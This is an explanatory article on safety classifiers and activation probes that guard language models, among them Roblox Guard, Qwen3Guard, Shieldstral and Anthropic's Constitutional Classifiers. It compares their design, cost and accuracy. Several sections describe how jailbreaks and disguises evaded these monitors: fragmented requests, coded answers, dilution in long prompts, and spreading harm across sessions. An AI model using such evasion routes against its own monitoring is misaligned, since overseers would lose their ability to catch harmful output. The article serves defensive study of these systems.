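Roblox, a games platform popular with children, has published much of how it built its own classifier, Roblox Guard 1.0. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) starts from the company's community rules, which have 25 categories. Terrorism and child exploitation would appear on almost any company's list, but soliciting donations and directing users to other platforms are more particular to Roblox. Some topics, such as dating, may also be acceptable in a product for adults but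 not in one for under-18s.

The company then needs requests and answers, some that break the rules and some that don't. Nandwana and colleagues gave the rules to a language model and had it write attempts to trick a chatbot in each category. Three other models wrote the answers. One was a version of Alibaba's Qwen with its refusals removed, presumably because a classifier can't learn what a harmful answer looks like from refusals alone.

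Two more models labelled each exchange as a violation or not. The team calibrated these judges against GPT-4o, which had found 90% of the violations marked by human experts and wrongly flagged 9% of the acceptable exchanges. If the judges were about as accurate, the classifier was trained on many wrong labels. Three public datasets brought the total to more than 384,000 examples.

The base model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already handles ordinary language, so fine-tuning only has to teach it to apply a policy and return a verdict. The desired output in a training example can include a label, a category and an explanation written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. The team varied the order of these parts so that the classifier would not depend on one format.

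Finally, the operator sets the threshold, preferably using harmless traffic from its own service. Suppose it runs 10,000 harmless requests through the classifier and is willing to block 20 of them. It puts the threshold just below the twentieth-highest score. It then runs harmful requests through the classifier to see how many score above the threshold. If too few do, the operator needs better training data or a stronger classifier, because lowering the threshold would block more than 20 of the harmless requests.

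### Ways of producing the label

Roblox Guard follows a pattern that Meta set with *Llama Guard* (2023). Meta's researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a fairly small set of labelled conversations. The resulting classifier takes a list of risk categories along with the content to be checked, and generates its verdict as text. Meta reported that it matched or beat existing moderation tools on two benchmarks.

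Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, works in the same way. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic models that uses the classifier, lists versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The classifier labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial, gives a category of harm and, for answers, reports whether the main model refused. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reserves "controversial" for text whose label depends on context or on the operator's policy. Operators can block or allow such text, depending on how strict they want to be. The team also built a version that scores an answer token by token as the main model writes it.

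Other classifiers are trained specifically to apply a policy they have never seen. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters, reads the operator's policy and reasons at length before giving a label. Mistral, a French AI company, chose a shorter route for Shieldstral, which has 3 billion parameters. The operator writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, compute the result from the model's raw scores for the two possible answers, $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$:

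$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the raw scores are 2 and 0, $s$ is 0.88, so the software flags the text at a threshold of 0.5. The operator changes the policy by changing the question, and the same interface would accept a question about criticism of a government. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* says the classifier runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, and anyone can download it.

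Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral on about 54.1 million examples, mostly from public datasets. They paired the same text with several questions, so that a message encouraging arson would get "yes" for violence and "no" for a related category. For another 4.4 million examples, a language model rewrote harmless text to break one rule but not a similar one. A classifier can't judge both rules correctly just by detecting that the text is generally unpleasant.

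The team measured the effect on categories that differed from those in training. After training on public data alone, 90.8% of the classifier's flags were correct, but it caught only 46.0% of the violations. The share of flags that are correct is the precision, and the share of violations caught is the recall. Makers usually combine them in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

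Here $F_1$ was 61.1%. Adding the rewritten examples raised it to 84.4%. Recall was 95.0%, but precision was 75.9%, so about a quarter of the flags were wrong. Averaging the weights of differently trained versions gave a better balance, with a precision of 92.0% and a recall of 85.7%. An operator should ask for both precision and recall, because $F_1$ alone does not show which kind of error a classifier makes.

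GLiGuard, a 0.3-billion-parameter model from Zaratiana and colleagues at Fastino Labs, classifies text without generating any. The software puts the names of all possible labels before the text, and the model processes the labels and text together, with every word able to influence every other. A small added network then gives each label a score. A single pass covers safety, refusal, 14 categories of harm and 11 kinds of jailbreak.

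LLaDA-Guard turns the question round. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, started from a model that learned to fill in missing words anywhere in a text. Their software hides some of the words and asks the model to restore them, once with the label "unsafe" and once with "safe". The score compares how well each label helps to explain the text:

$$s = \log P(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log P(\text{text} \mid \text{safe})$$

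A positive score means the text is unsafe. The researchers wanted the whole text to count, so that one alarming word would have less influence. By default, the software tries three sets of hidden words with each label, so it reconstructs each text six times.

| Guard | Parameters | Input besides the text | Output | Work per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7 billion | List of categories | Written verdict | A few tokens |
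| Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Instructions | Three-way label, category, refusal | A few tokens; 423–486 ms for the largest |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 8 billion | Policy categories | Written verdict | A few tokens or more |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | Written policy | Reasoning, then a label | Many tokens |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | Yes-or-no question | Score from 0 to 1 | One token |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | List of labels | Scores for all labels | One pass; 26–73 ms |
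| LLaDA-Guard | 8 billion | Each label in turn | Score | Six reconstructions |

GLiGuard's makers measured these times, in milliseconds, on the same type of graphics card for both models, using texts of 64 to 1,024 tokens. They also timed Google's ShieldGemma, which has 27 billion parameters but returns only yes or no. It took 85 to 314 milliseconds, less than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, so writing out a verdict evidently adds more time than a large increase in model size.

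Accuracy is harder to compare, because nearly all published scores come from developers testing their own classifiers against rivals. Calvi and colleagues report an average $F_1$ of 84.9% on text for both Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard. On a test of unfamiliar policies, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%. Because Mistral made both the test and the lower-scoring model, the result is fairly convincing evidence that reasoning, greater size or both help a classifier apply a new policy.

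Zaratiana and colleagues report that GLiGuard scored 87.7% on requests and 82.7% on answers, close behind the largest Qwen3Guard model at 88.7% and 84.1%. The gap was wider on answers to XSTest, a suite of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions and their harmful counterparts, where GLiGuard scored 74.3% and Qwen3Guard 92.1%. GLiGuard's makers acknowledge that it reacts too readily to harmless trigger words, so an operator who receives many requests containing them might prefer Qwen3Guard, although it is slower.

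Lek and colleagues report an average $F_1$ of 84.91% for LLaDA-Guard, 84.83% for the 2024 open guard WildGuard, and 82.75% for the largest Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard's advantage is clearer on harmless requests with alarming words, where it was right 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.0% for WildGuard and 80.2% for Qwen3Guard. It also made fewer high-confidence mistakes, which helps an operator who wants people to review only doubtful cases. Llama Guard 3 did better on the harmless requests, at 94.8%, but had a lower average $F_1$ on the other tests.

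Scores from different papers can't safely be combined into one ranking. On the SafeRLHF benchmark, Llama Guard 4 scored 42.5% in Zaratiana and colleagues' tests and 87.6% in Lek and colleagues'. WildGuard scored 64.2% and 92.4%, respectively. The teams probably prepared the data differently, since both classifiers scored higher in Lek and colleagues' tests and WildGuard ranked above Llama Guard 4 in both.

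### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

General-purpose guards cover many kinds of harm, but *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on one extreme risk, help with making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its main target is the universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. A person without scientific training would need many reliable answers to make such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is less dangerous.

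The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics include acquiring, producing and dispersing the most dangerous chemicals. The allowed topics include school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking. This list does the same job as the harmless look-alikes in safety tuning. The team turned the rules into training data in five steps:

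1. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests across the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model filters out any refusals.
3. Software makes variants of the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreaks.
4. A model uses descriptions of known attacks to write new ones.
5. The team adds ordinary harmless material, collected from contractors rather than customers.

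When a new threat appears, the team can edit the rules and generate new data without having people write thousands of dangerous examples.

One classifier reads the user's input and another reads the answer. The second has to recognise a harmful answer before it is complete, so its loss includes a term for every token:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(y, p_t)$$

Here $y$ indicates whether the full answer of $T$ tokens is harmful, and $p_t$ is the classifier's estimated probability of harm after $t$ tokens. The function $\ell$ is the negative log probability of the correct label. The term $L_{\text{text}}$, weighted by $\lambda$, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token and helps prevent overfitting. During training, the team gradually replaced the current estimate with the highest estimate so far, because the software can't reverse a decision to cut off an answer.

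#### The human test

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype in which classifiers made from Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded the same model. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). They were offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An automatic grader compared each answer with what an unguarded model would have produced.

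None of the 113 reports contained answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's for all ten questions. When the answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no tester succeeded on more than six across all their reports. One report first looked like a complete success, but a software error had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the output. Most of the best reports relied on weaknesses in the grader, for example by including very long answers that scored marks because of their length.

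Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* later reported one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty on the first-generation system. The original paper reports none, so this one presumably came from another round of testing.

On a sample of the testers' prompts, 14% of attacks succeeded against Claude with safety training but no classifiers. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Even against a model with no safety training, only 16% succeeded, because testers had often changed the meaning of the question to get it past the classifiers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well safety training works against attacks designed for it.

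Sharma and colleagues also estimated what partial success would be worth to an attacker. They assumed that an attacker with an unguarded model completes each step of a process with 95% probability. Against the classifiers, the attacker gets full detail for 60% of steps and half the detail, with a 50% chance of success, for the rest. The average chance per step is then

$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

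The chance of completing 50 steps falls from about 8% to about two in a million. The calculation treats the steps as independent and allows no second attempts, but a real attacker could notice a failure and ask again. The researchers present the figures only as an illustration, and the real reduction could be far smaller.

#### The cheaper system

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical. For a second system, the team used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku for both classifiers and a different constitution, which covered chemical weapons and had a much longer list of allowed topics. They chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within set limits. On one set of multi-turn conversations, for example, the share flagged could be at most half a percentage point higher than without classifiers.

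In automated tests, the success rate of jailbreaks unlike those in the training data fell from 86% to below 5%. The refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. In the traffic sample behind that estimate, inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600, so nearly all of the text the classifiers processed was input.

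These figures all come from Anthropic, but they describe two systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the one that refused 44% of traffic, while the one with the small rise in refusals faced only automated attacks. To partly close this gap in testing, the team trained the improved kind of classifier on the original constitution. It did better than the prototype on the testers' old prompts, with a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, but those prompts weren't designed to defeat it. Anthropic has since had people test a successor that needs much less compute and has a refusal rate of 0.05%. It uses linear probes, which read the main model's internal activations (*Constitutional Classifiers++*).

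### Text unlike the training examples

A classifier's training and test data often come from similar sources. GLiGuard, for instance, was trained on WildGuard's training set and tested partly on WildGuard's test set. A bank or hospital that uses GLiGuard may send it very different text.

Specialist vocabulary can make a harmful request hard to recognise. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset to allow for risk, so someone who asks how to conceal large haircuts is asking for help with misleading accounts. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law and had GPT-4o write harmful requests based on them. They trained their own 7-billion-parameter guard on this and more general data, then compared it with other guards. The table shows the guards' $F_1$ scores, in per cent, for requests.

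| Guard | Average on public benchmarks | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 36.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama Guard | 69.7 | 66.3 | 41.2 | 65.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.9 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 |
| WildGuard | 84.2 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 |
| ExpGuard | 85.7 | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 |

Llama Guard's score fell by more than a third in medicine, but WildGuard did about as well in the three professions as on the public benchmarks, so specialist language does not lower the score of every general guard. OpenAI's moderation service probably failed because of its categories rather than the specialist language. They centre on harms such as hate and violence, and a classifier can't be expected to flag accounting fraud if its policy leaves fraud out.

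When Choi and colleagues trained ExpGuard without the specialist examples, its score fell from 93.3% to 85.3% on requests but only from 92.7% to 92.0% on answers. This may be because harmful answers make explicit what jargon hides in the requests. The results favour ExpGuard somewhat, because the same process produced its training and test data. Experts checked only the financial labels, and those experts were among the paper's authors.

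Guards can be less accurate on long texts, even when every word is ordinary. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) studied a guard that has no training stage and instead compares a language model's internal activations on a new text with those on 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples. Ronchetti measured the probability that a harmful text scores higher than a harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.742 for texts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 for texts of more than 1,000. Comparing the long texts with longer examples raised their figure to 0.722, and also scoring them in sections raised it to 0.828.

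Fine-tuned guards may cope better with long inputs, but they can still miss harmful text in them. When Lek and colleagues added more and more harmless filler around a harmful passage, several guards missed the passage more often if it came near the beginning. Benchmarks with short prompts would not reveal this. The average input in Anthropic's sample was far longer than the longest text on which Zaratiana and colleagues timed GLiGuard.

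For languages other than English, makers publish more about coverage than about accuracy. The Qwen team says Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects. The two multilingual benchmarks that Calvi and colleagues used cover 17 and 28, so even a high average score leaves most of the 119 untested. ExpGuard's data are entirely in English. Sharma and colleagues included translations in their training data, which should help against attackers who switch languages. A service with many Swahili or Tamil speakers would still need to test its classifier on both harmless and harmful requests in those languages.

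Sometimes the labels are in dispute. Choi and colleagues label as harmful a question about arbitrage betting (profiting from differences between bookmakers' odds), though they note that the practice isn't always illegal. A guard that lets the question through loses marks on their test but might gain them on another. Calvi and colleagues found many wrong labels in public datasets and removed examples where a language model assigned a different label. This removes mistakes, but it probably also removes difficult cases and leaves the classifier with that model's standard for what counts as harmful.

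Roblox had three policy experts label each exchange in its test set and kept a label only if at least two agreed. But 1,980 of the 2,872 exchanges break no rule, and seven categories of violation have five examples or fewer. Intellectual property has one, so a classifier's score in that category can only be 0% or 100%.

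## How classifiers check a conversation as it happens

A chatbot's provider has to check conversations while they are still going on, because by the end of a long answer the user has already read most of it. But running a large model over every word can cost almost as much as running the chatbot. Anthropic's second generation of Constitutional Classifiers is the best-documented attempt to make these checks both timely and affordable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the original aim of blocking help with weapons of mass destruction but changed what the classifiers take as input and when they run.

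### The path of one exchange

Imagine that a nurse asks Claude how a pesticide poisons people and how to treat a patient who has swallowed some. Anthropic's final system would handle the exchange roughly like this:

1. While Claude writes its answer, a linear probe computes a harm score at every token from the model's internal activations.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, nothing more happens and the nurse gets the answer. About 94.5% of traffic takes this route.
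3. If the score crosses the threshold, perhaps because the subject is poison, the software escalates the exchange to a larger classifier, which reads the question and the answer so far.
4. The software combines the two scores. If the result is low, Claude carries on and the nurse notices nothing. If it is high, the software blocks the answer.

At the last step, some providers fall back to a less capable model, so the user still gets some kind of answer.

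Whether a check can stop an answer in time depends on how the operator connects it to the model. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that offers two arrangements. A probe can run inline, where the model waits for each score before producing the next token, so the software can stop the answer at that point. It can also run alongside the model, which adds no delay but may flag a problem only after the user has received some of the text. The operator must also decide what happens when an inline check takes too long. Letting the text through (failing open) leaves a gap in the defence, while stopping it (failing closed) interrupts honest users whenever something breaks.

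After the software error in Anthropic's first human test, Cunningham and colleagues again found bugs that worked as jailbreaks. They recommend testing the system end to end, because even a perfect classifier doesn't help if the software fails to act on its output.

### Reading the answer together with the request

The earlier system had one classifier for the request and another for the answer, and the second did not receive the request. Further testing found two kinds of attack that exploited this separation. Some attackers scattered harmless-looking pieces of a harmful request through a longer text and left the model to put them together. Others got the model to disguise its answer. In Anthropic's example, the answer refers to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", so it appears to be about cooking unless the classifier also receives the request that set up the code.

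These attacks also make the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker would therefore get poorer instructions than an honest user could in principle get, but the gap between the two results suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

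The researchers replaced their separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It judges the request alone, then together with the answer as each new batch of tokens arrives. They used their existing input classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the whole exchange without any special training. Checking took 50% more computation because the old output classifier had been smaller.

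Anthropic then paid people to attack both versions. The researchers counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours developing each. Only one jailbreak against the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to develop.

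Two vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts is weak evidence that exchange classifiers are an improvement. At the older system's rate, that many attempts would have produced about four, and chance alone would give two or fewer about one time in five. A stronger reason to believe in exchange classifiers is that they supply the information the disguises removed. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) reports a similar effect in a small language model that answers questions using retrieved documents. When the final check on the answer was denied the evidence gathered in earlier steps, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, although every component was still in place.

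### Cascades

Most traffic is obviously harmless, so it is wasteful to use as much computing on a cake recipe as on a question about nerve agents. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little computing checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate one. The first classifier can be wrong quite often because its flags lead to another check, not a refusal. Its operator can therefore set a low threshold and catch nearly all the harmful cases, along with many harmless ones.

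Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two exchange classifiers. The larger was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller cost about a third as much to run. About 10% of traffic went on to the larger one. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

which is less than half the cost of using the larger classifier for everything. The real saving over the original exchange classifier was bigger, a factor of 5.4, but the switch to an updated model accounted for a factor of three by itself. The smaller classifier made up about 77% of the remaining cost (0.33 out of 0.43). Escalating fewer exchanges could therefore save little more, and any large saving had to come from a cheaper first check.

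Google DeepMind arrived at a similar design for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with two thresholds. The software lets through prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. In tests, a cascade of this kind made slightly fewer errors than the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since put probes into its public Gemini products.

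In a cascade, the larger classifier checks only what the smaller one flags, so an attacker who can keep the smaller one's score low doesn't need to fool the larger one.

### How a linear probe works

As a language model processes a token, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, the activations, which the next layer uses. Software normally throws them away afterwards. A probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

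$$z_t = u \cdot a_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t)$$

Here $a_t$ holds the activations at token $t$, $u$ holds the probe's weights and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns the raw score $z_t$ into a probability of harm. Suppose there were only three activations (2, 1 and 1), with weights of 0.5, −1 and 2, and $b$ = −1. The raw score would be 1 − 1 + 2 − 1 = 1, and the probability would be about 0.73. Anthropic's probe does the same with the activations from every layer of the model.

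A probe adds little computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

#### Averaging over neighbouring tokens

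A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless text. During training, the researchers therefore average the raw scores of the current token and the 15 before it:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

If one token in a 16-token window scores 10 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is −1.25. The probability of harm is then about 0.22, whereas the high-scoring token alone would have made it almost 1. A harmful passage usually keeps the scores high for many tokens in a row, so the average stays high too. Much shorter or longer windows gave worse results. The deployed system uses a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

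#### The softmax-weighted loss

Training is harder than it looks from the formula, because each label applies to a whole exchange but the probe has to give a score at every token. For example, two exchanges might open with the same paragraph of school chemistry, after which one stays harmless and the other explains how to make a weapon. The shared paragraph would be labelled "harmless" in one and "harmful" in the other. If the loss treated all tokens alike, the probe would do best by giving the paragraph a 0.5 probability of being harmful, although nothing in it is dangerous.

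The researchers' solution is to give each token its own weight in the loss:

$$L = \sum_t w_t\, \ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

As before, $\ell$ is the negative log probability of the correct label $y$. The weights $w_t$ add up to 1, and tokens with high scores get most of the weight. The constant $\tau$, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how sharply the weight is concentrated on those tokens. If an opening token scores −4 and a later, harmful one scores 3, the opening token gets less than a thousandth of the weight. The probe can then rate the school chemistry as harmless while adding almost nothing to the loss, even when the exchange later becomes harmful.

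In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on the tokens closest to triggering a false alarm. This suits a system in which a single flag can end an answer, even if the rest of the answer is harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues report that roughly 1.4% of attacks got past the probe in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers. The probe did better than the smaller of the two text classifiers in the cascade and almost as well as the larger one. Leaving out the averaging, the weighted loss or some of the layers made it worse. The 1.4% figure may be too low, because the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even near the end of the answer. The probe also flagged harmless science questions more often than the text classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it block anything alone.

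### The final system and its results

Anthropic's production system uses a probe for the first check and a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 for the second. For escalated exchanges, the software combines their raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the nurse's question about pesticide gets 1.5 from the probe and −4 from the classifier. The combined score is 0.825 − 1.8, or about −1, so with a threshold of 0 the answer would go through. Including the probe's score helps because the probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on the testers' attacks agreed less closely than those of the two text classifiers did, and the combination beat either one alone. In the earlier experiments, the researchers chose the weights using the same attacks they reported results on, which can inflate the results, but a plain average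 did nearly as well.

The table compares the four systems. Cost is relative to the separate classifiers.

| System | Computing cost | Real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
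| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much computing power as the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the higher figure comes from the cheaper first-generation system of 2025. The researchers' later version of that design refused 0.073% of real traffic, and compared with that version the drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The measurements also come from different periods. The 0.05% comes from a December 2025 shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system processed real traffic without acting on its verdicts.

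People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, with rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. The vulnerability counts in the table for the three newer systems (1, 2 and 5) are too small to show which is the hardest to break. Together, the three had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older system's rate, which is decent evidence that the new approach is stronger.

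The comparison is weaker because the test conditions changed. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced half of the questions, gave testers sample questions with marking schemes, and moved reward money from partial jailbreaks to universal ones. The samples should have helped the testers, but smaller rewards for partial jailbreaks may have discouraged them from reporting attacks that worked on only six or seven questions. The systems also guarded different Claude models, although the researchers argue that the classifier matters more than the model behind it.

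Expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two text classifiers, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

### Rare harm and false alarms

When harm is very rare, even a false-positive rate of 0.05% produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. It flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is

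$$\frac{95}{95 + 5{,}000} \approx 1.9\%$$

For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what a flag leads to. If it blocks an answer, 5,000 users each lose one answer, or one exchange in 2,000. Blocking an answer on a single flag is reasonable, and many people would accept those losses to stop 95 attempts at getting help with a nerve agent. If a flag closes the user's account, the provider punishes more than 50 innocent people for each guilty one, because a single flag is very poor evidence about the person who triggered it.

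Escalating flagged exchanges to a further check makes a weak signal much more useful. Suppose the further check catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Of the 5,095 flagged exchanges, it would flag about 90 harmful and 50 harmless ones, so 64% of the final flags would be right. It would also miss about five harmful exchanges that the earlier check caught. This calculation assumes that the further check doesn't repeat the earlier check's mistakes. A toxicology question that misleads one text classifier may well mislead another, so it helps if the two checks use different evidence.

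Anthropic's probe escalates too many harmless exchanges for the system to refuse them all. It escalated 5.5% of traffic, which would be 550,000 of the 10 million exchanges. Even if those included all 100 harmful ones, fewer than one in 5,000 escalated exchanges would be harmful. In the shadow deployment, only 0.05% of traffic ended in a flag, so the combined score cleared more than 99% of what the probe had escalated.

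Kramár and colleagues accounted for this concern when they chose thresholds. In their measure of error, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. A false alarm on a harmless security question that looked like an attack counted less than half as much as a missed attack. Other developers might choose different weights, and those building a system to detect bioweapons probably should.

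Long sessions make false alarms more likely. If a system checks an AI agent's work 200 times in a session and each check has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly 10%, assuming the errors are independent. An interruption halfway through a long task can also waste all the work done so far.

### Long texts and weaker checkers

A guard classifier that is smaller than the model it guards may miss things that the larger model understands. Kramár and colleagues hid requests for help with cyberattacks in very long prompts made up mostly of program code. As the checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of them, and the weaker Flash Lite missed 55.41%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is stronger than Flash, missed 13.42%, so a stronger model isn't always the better checker.

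Probes avoid part of this problem because they work from the guarded model's own activations. If the model has to decode a disguised request to answer it, those activations may contain some trace of the decoded meaning. A badly designed probe can still miss it. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99.13% of the attacks in long prompts, since a few harmful sentences hardly affect an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The version the researchers selected takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, and it missed 3.03%. But when a probe relies on the highest score, a longer text has more chances to trigger a false alarm. One of the other designs flagged 43.97% of harmless long prompts.

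Anthropic's moving average also covers only a short stretch of text, so it should resist this kind of dilution. But Anthropic's published probe tests cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so they don't show how well the method works on much longer ones.

Anthropic also argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its output. Google's results don't support this as a general rule. When another model rewrote harmful requests as innocent-looking stories, the selected probe missed 42.46% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%. Flash also flagged more of the harmless security questions, so the comparison isn't quite even, but disguised requests could clearly get past the probe. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

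*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI, a language model developer, designed for agents, whose median session is about 19,000 tokens long. The probe has a small memory, so each score reflects earlier parts of the session as well as the current token. The researchers also changed the labels by having another language model divide each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and label each chunk separately. A harmless opening then gets a harmless label, which avoids much of the problem that Anthropic's weighted loss was meant to solve.

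With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions used for calibration, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that read the text, caught 72.7%. In one example, a user presented destroying a company's billing records as routine housekeeping. The probe flagged both the request and the agent's commands, while Kimi K3 flagged neither. But Kimi K3 had no special training for this job, and on single requests the text classifiers did better than the probe when the researchers allowed few false alarms. The result is good evidence for specialised training on long sessions, but weaker evidence that activations are a better source than text.

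At the 5% setting, the probe flagged only 18 (0.56%) of a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Reflection's model, Beam. The probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but it still missed at least one attack for 16 of the 88 harmful goals. The attacker, an automated system, had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt its attacks to it.

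Even a probe that needs very little computation slows a real service. When it shared a graphics processor with Beam and 64 people used the system at once, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With its own processor, the probe reduced output by only 0.6%, but the operator had to pay for the extra hardware.

A probe is also tied to the version of the model whose activations it learned from, as the 2026 paper *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* notes. Updating or fine-tuning the model can change its activations while the probe's weights stay the same, so an operator should retest the probe after each change. A text classifier is easier to reuse with another model.

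### Harm spread over many requests

All these systems judge one exchange or one session, but an attacker can spread a project across many sessions. Someone planning a break-in might ask about a company's software on Monday, a known flaw on Tuesday and a script for copying files on Wednesday, each time from a different account. A network administrator could have a good reason to ask any of these questions. Stolen credentials cause a similar problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary individually.

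A provider has to keep records and compare them to find such patterns. From June 2026, Anthropic stored prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had ruled out storage (*Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*). Banks, hospitals and law firms objected because many work under strict rules about who may see their data.
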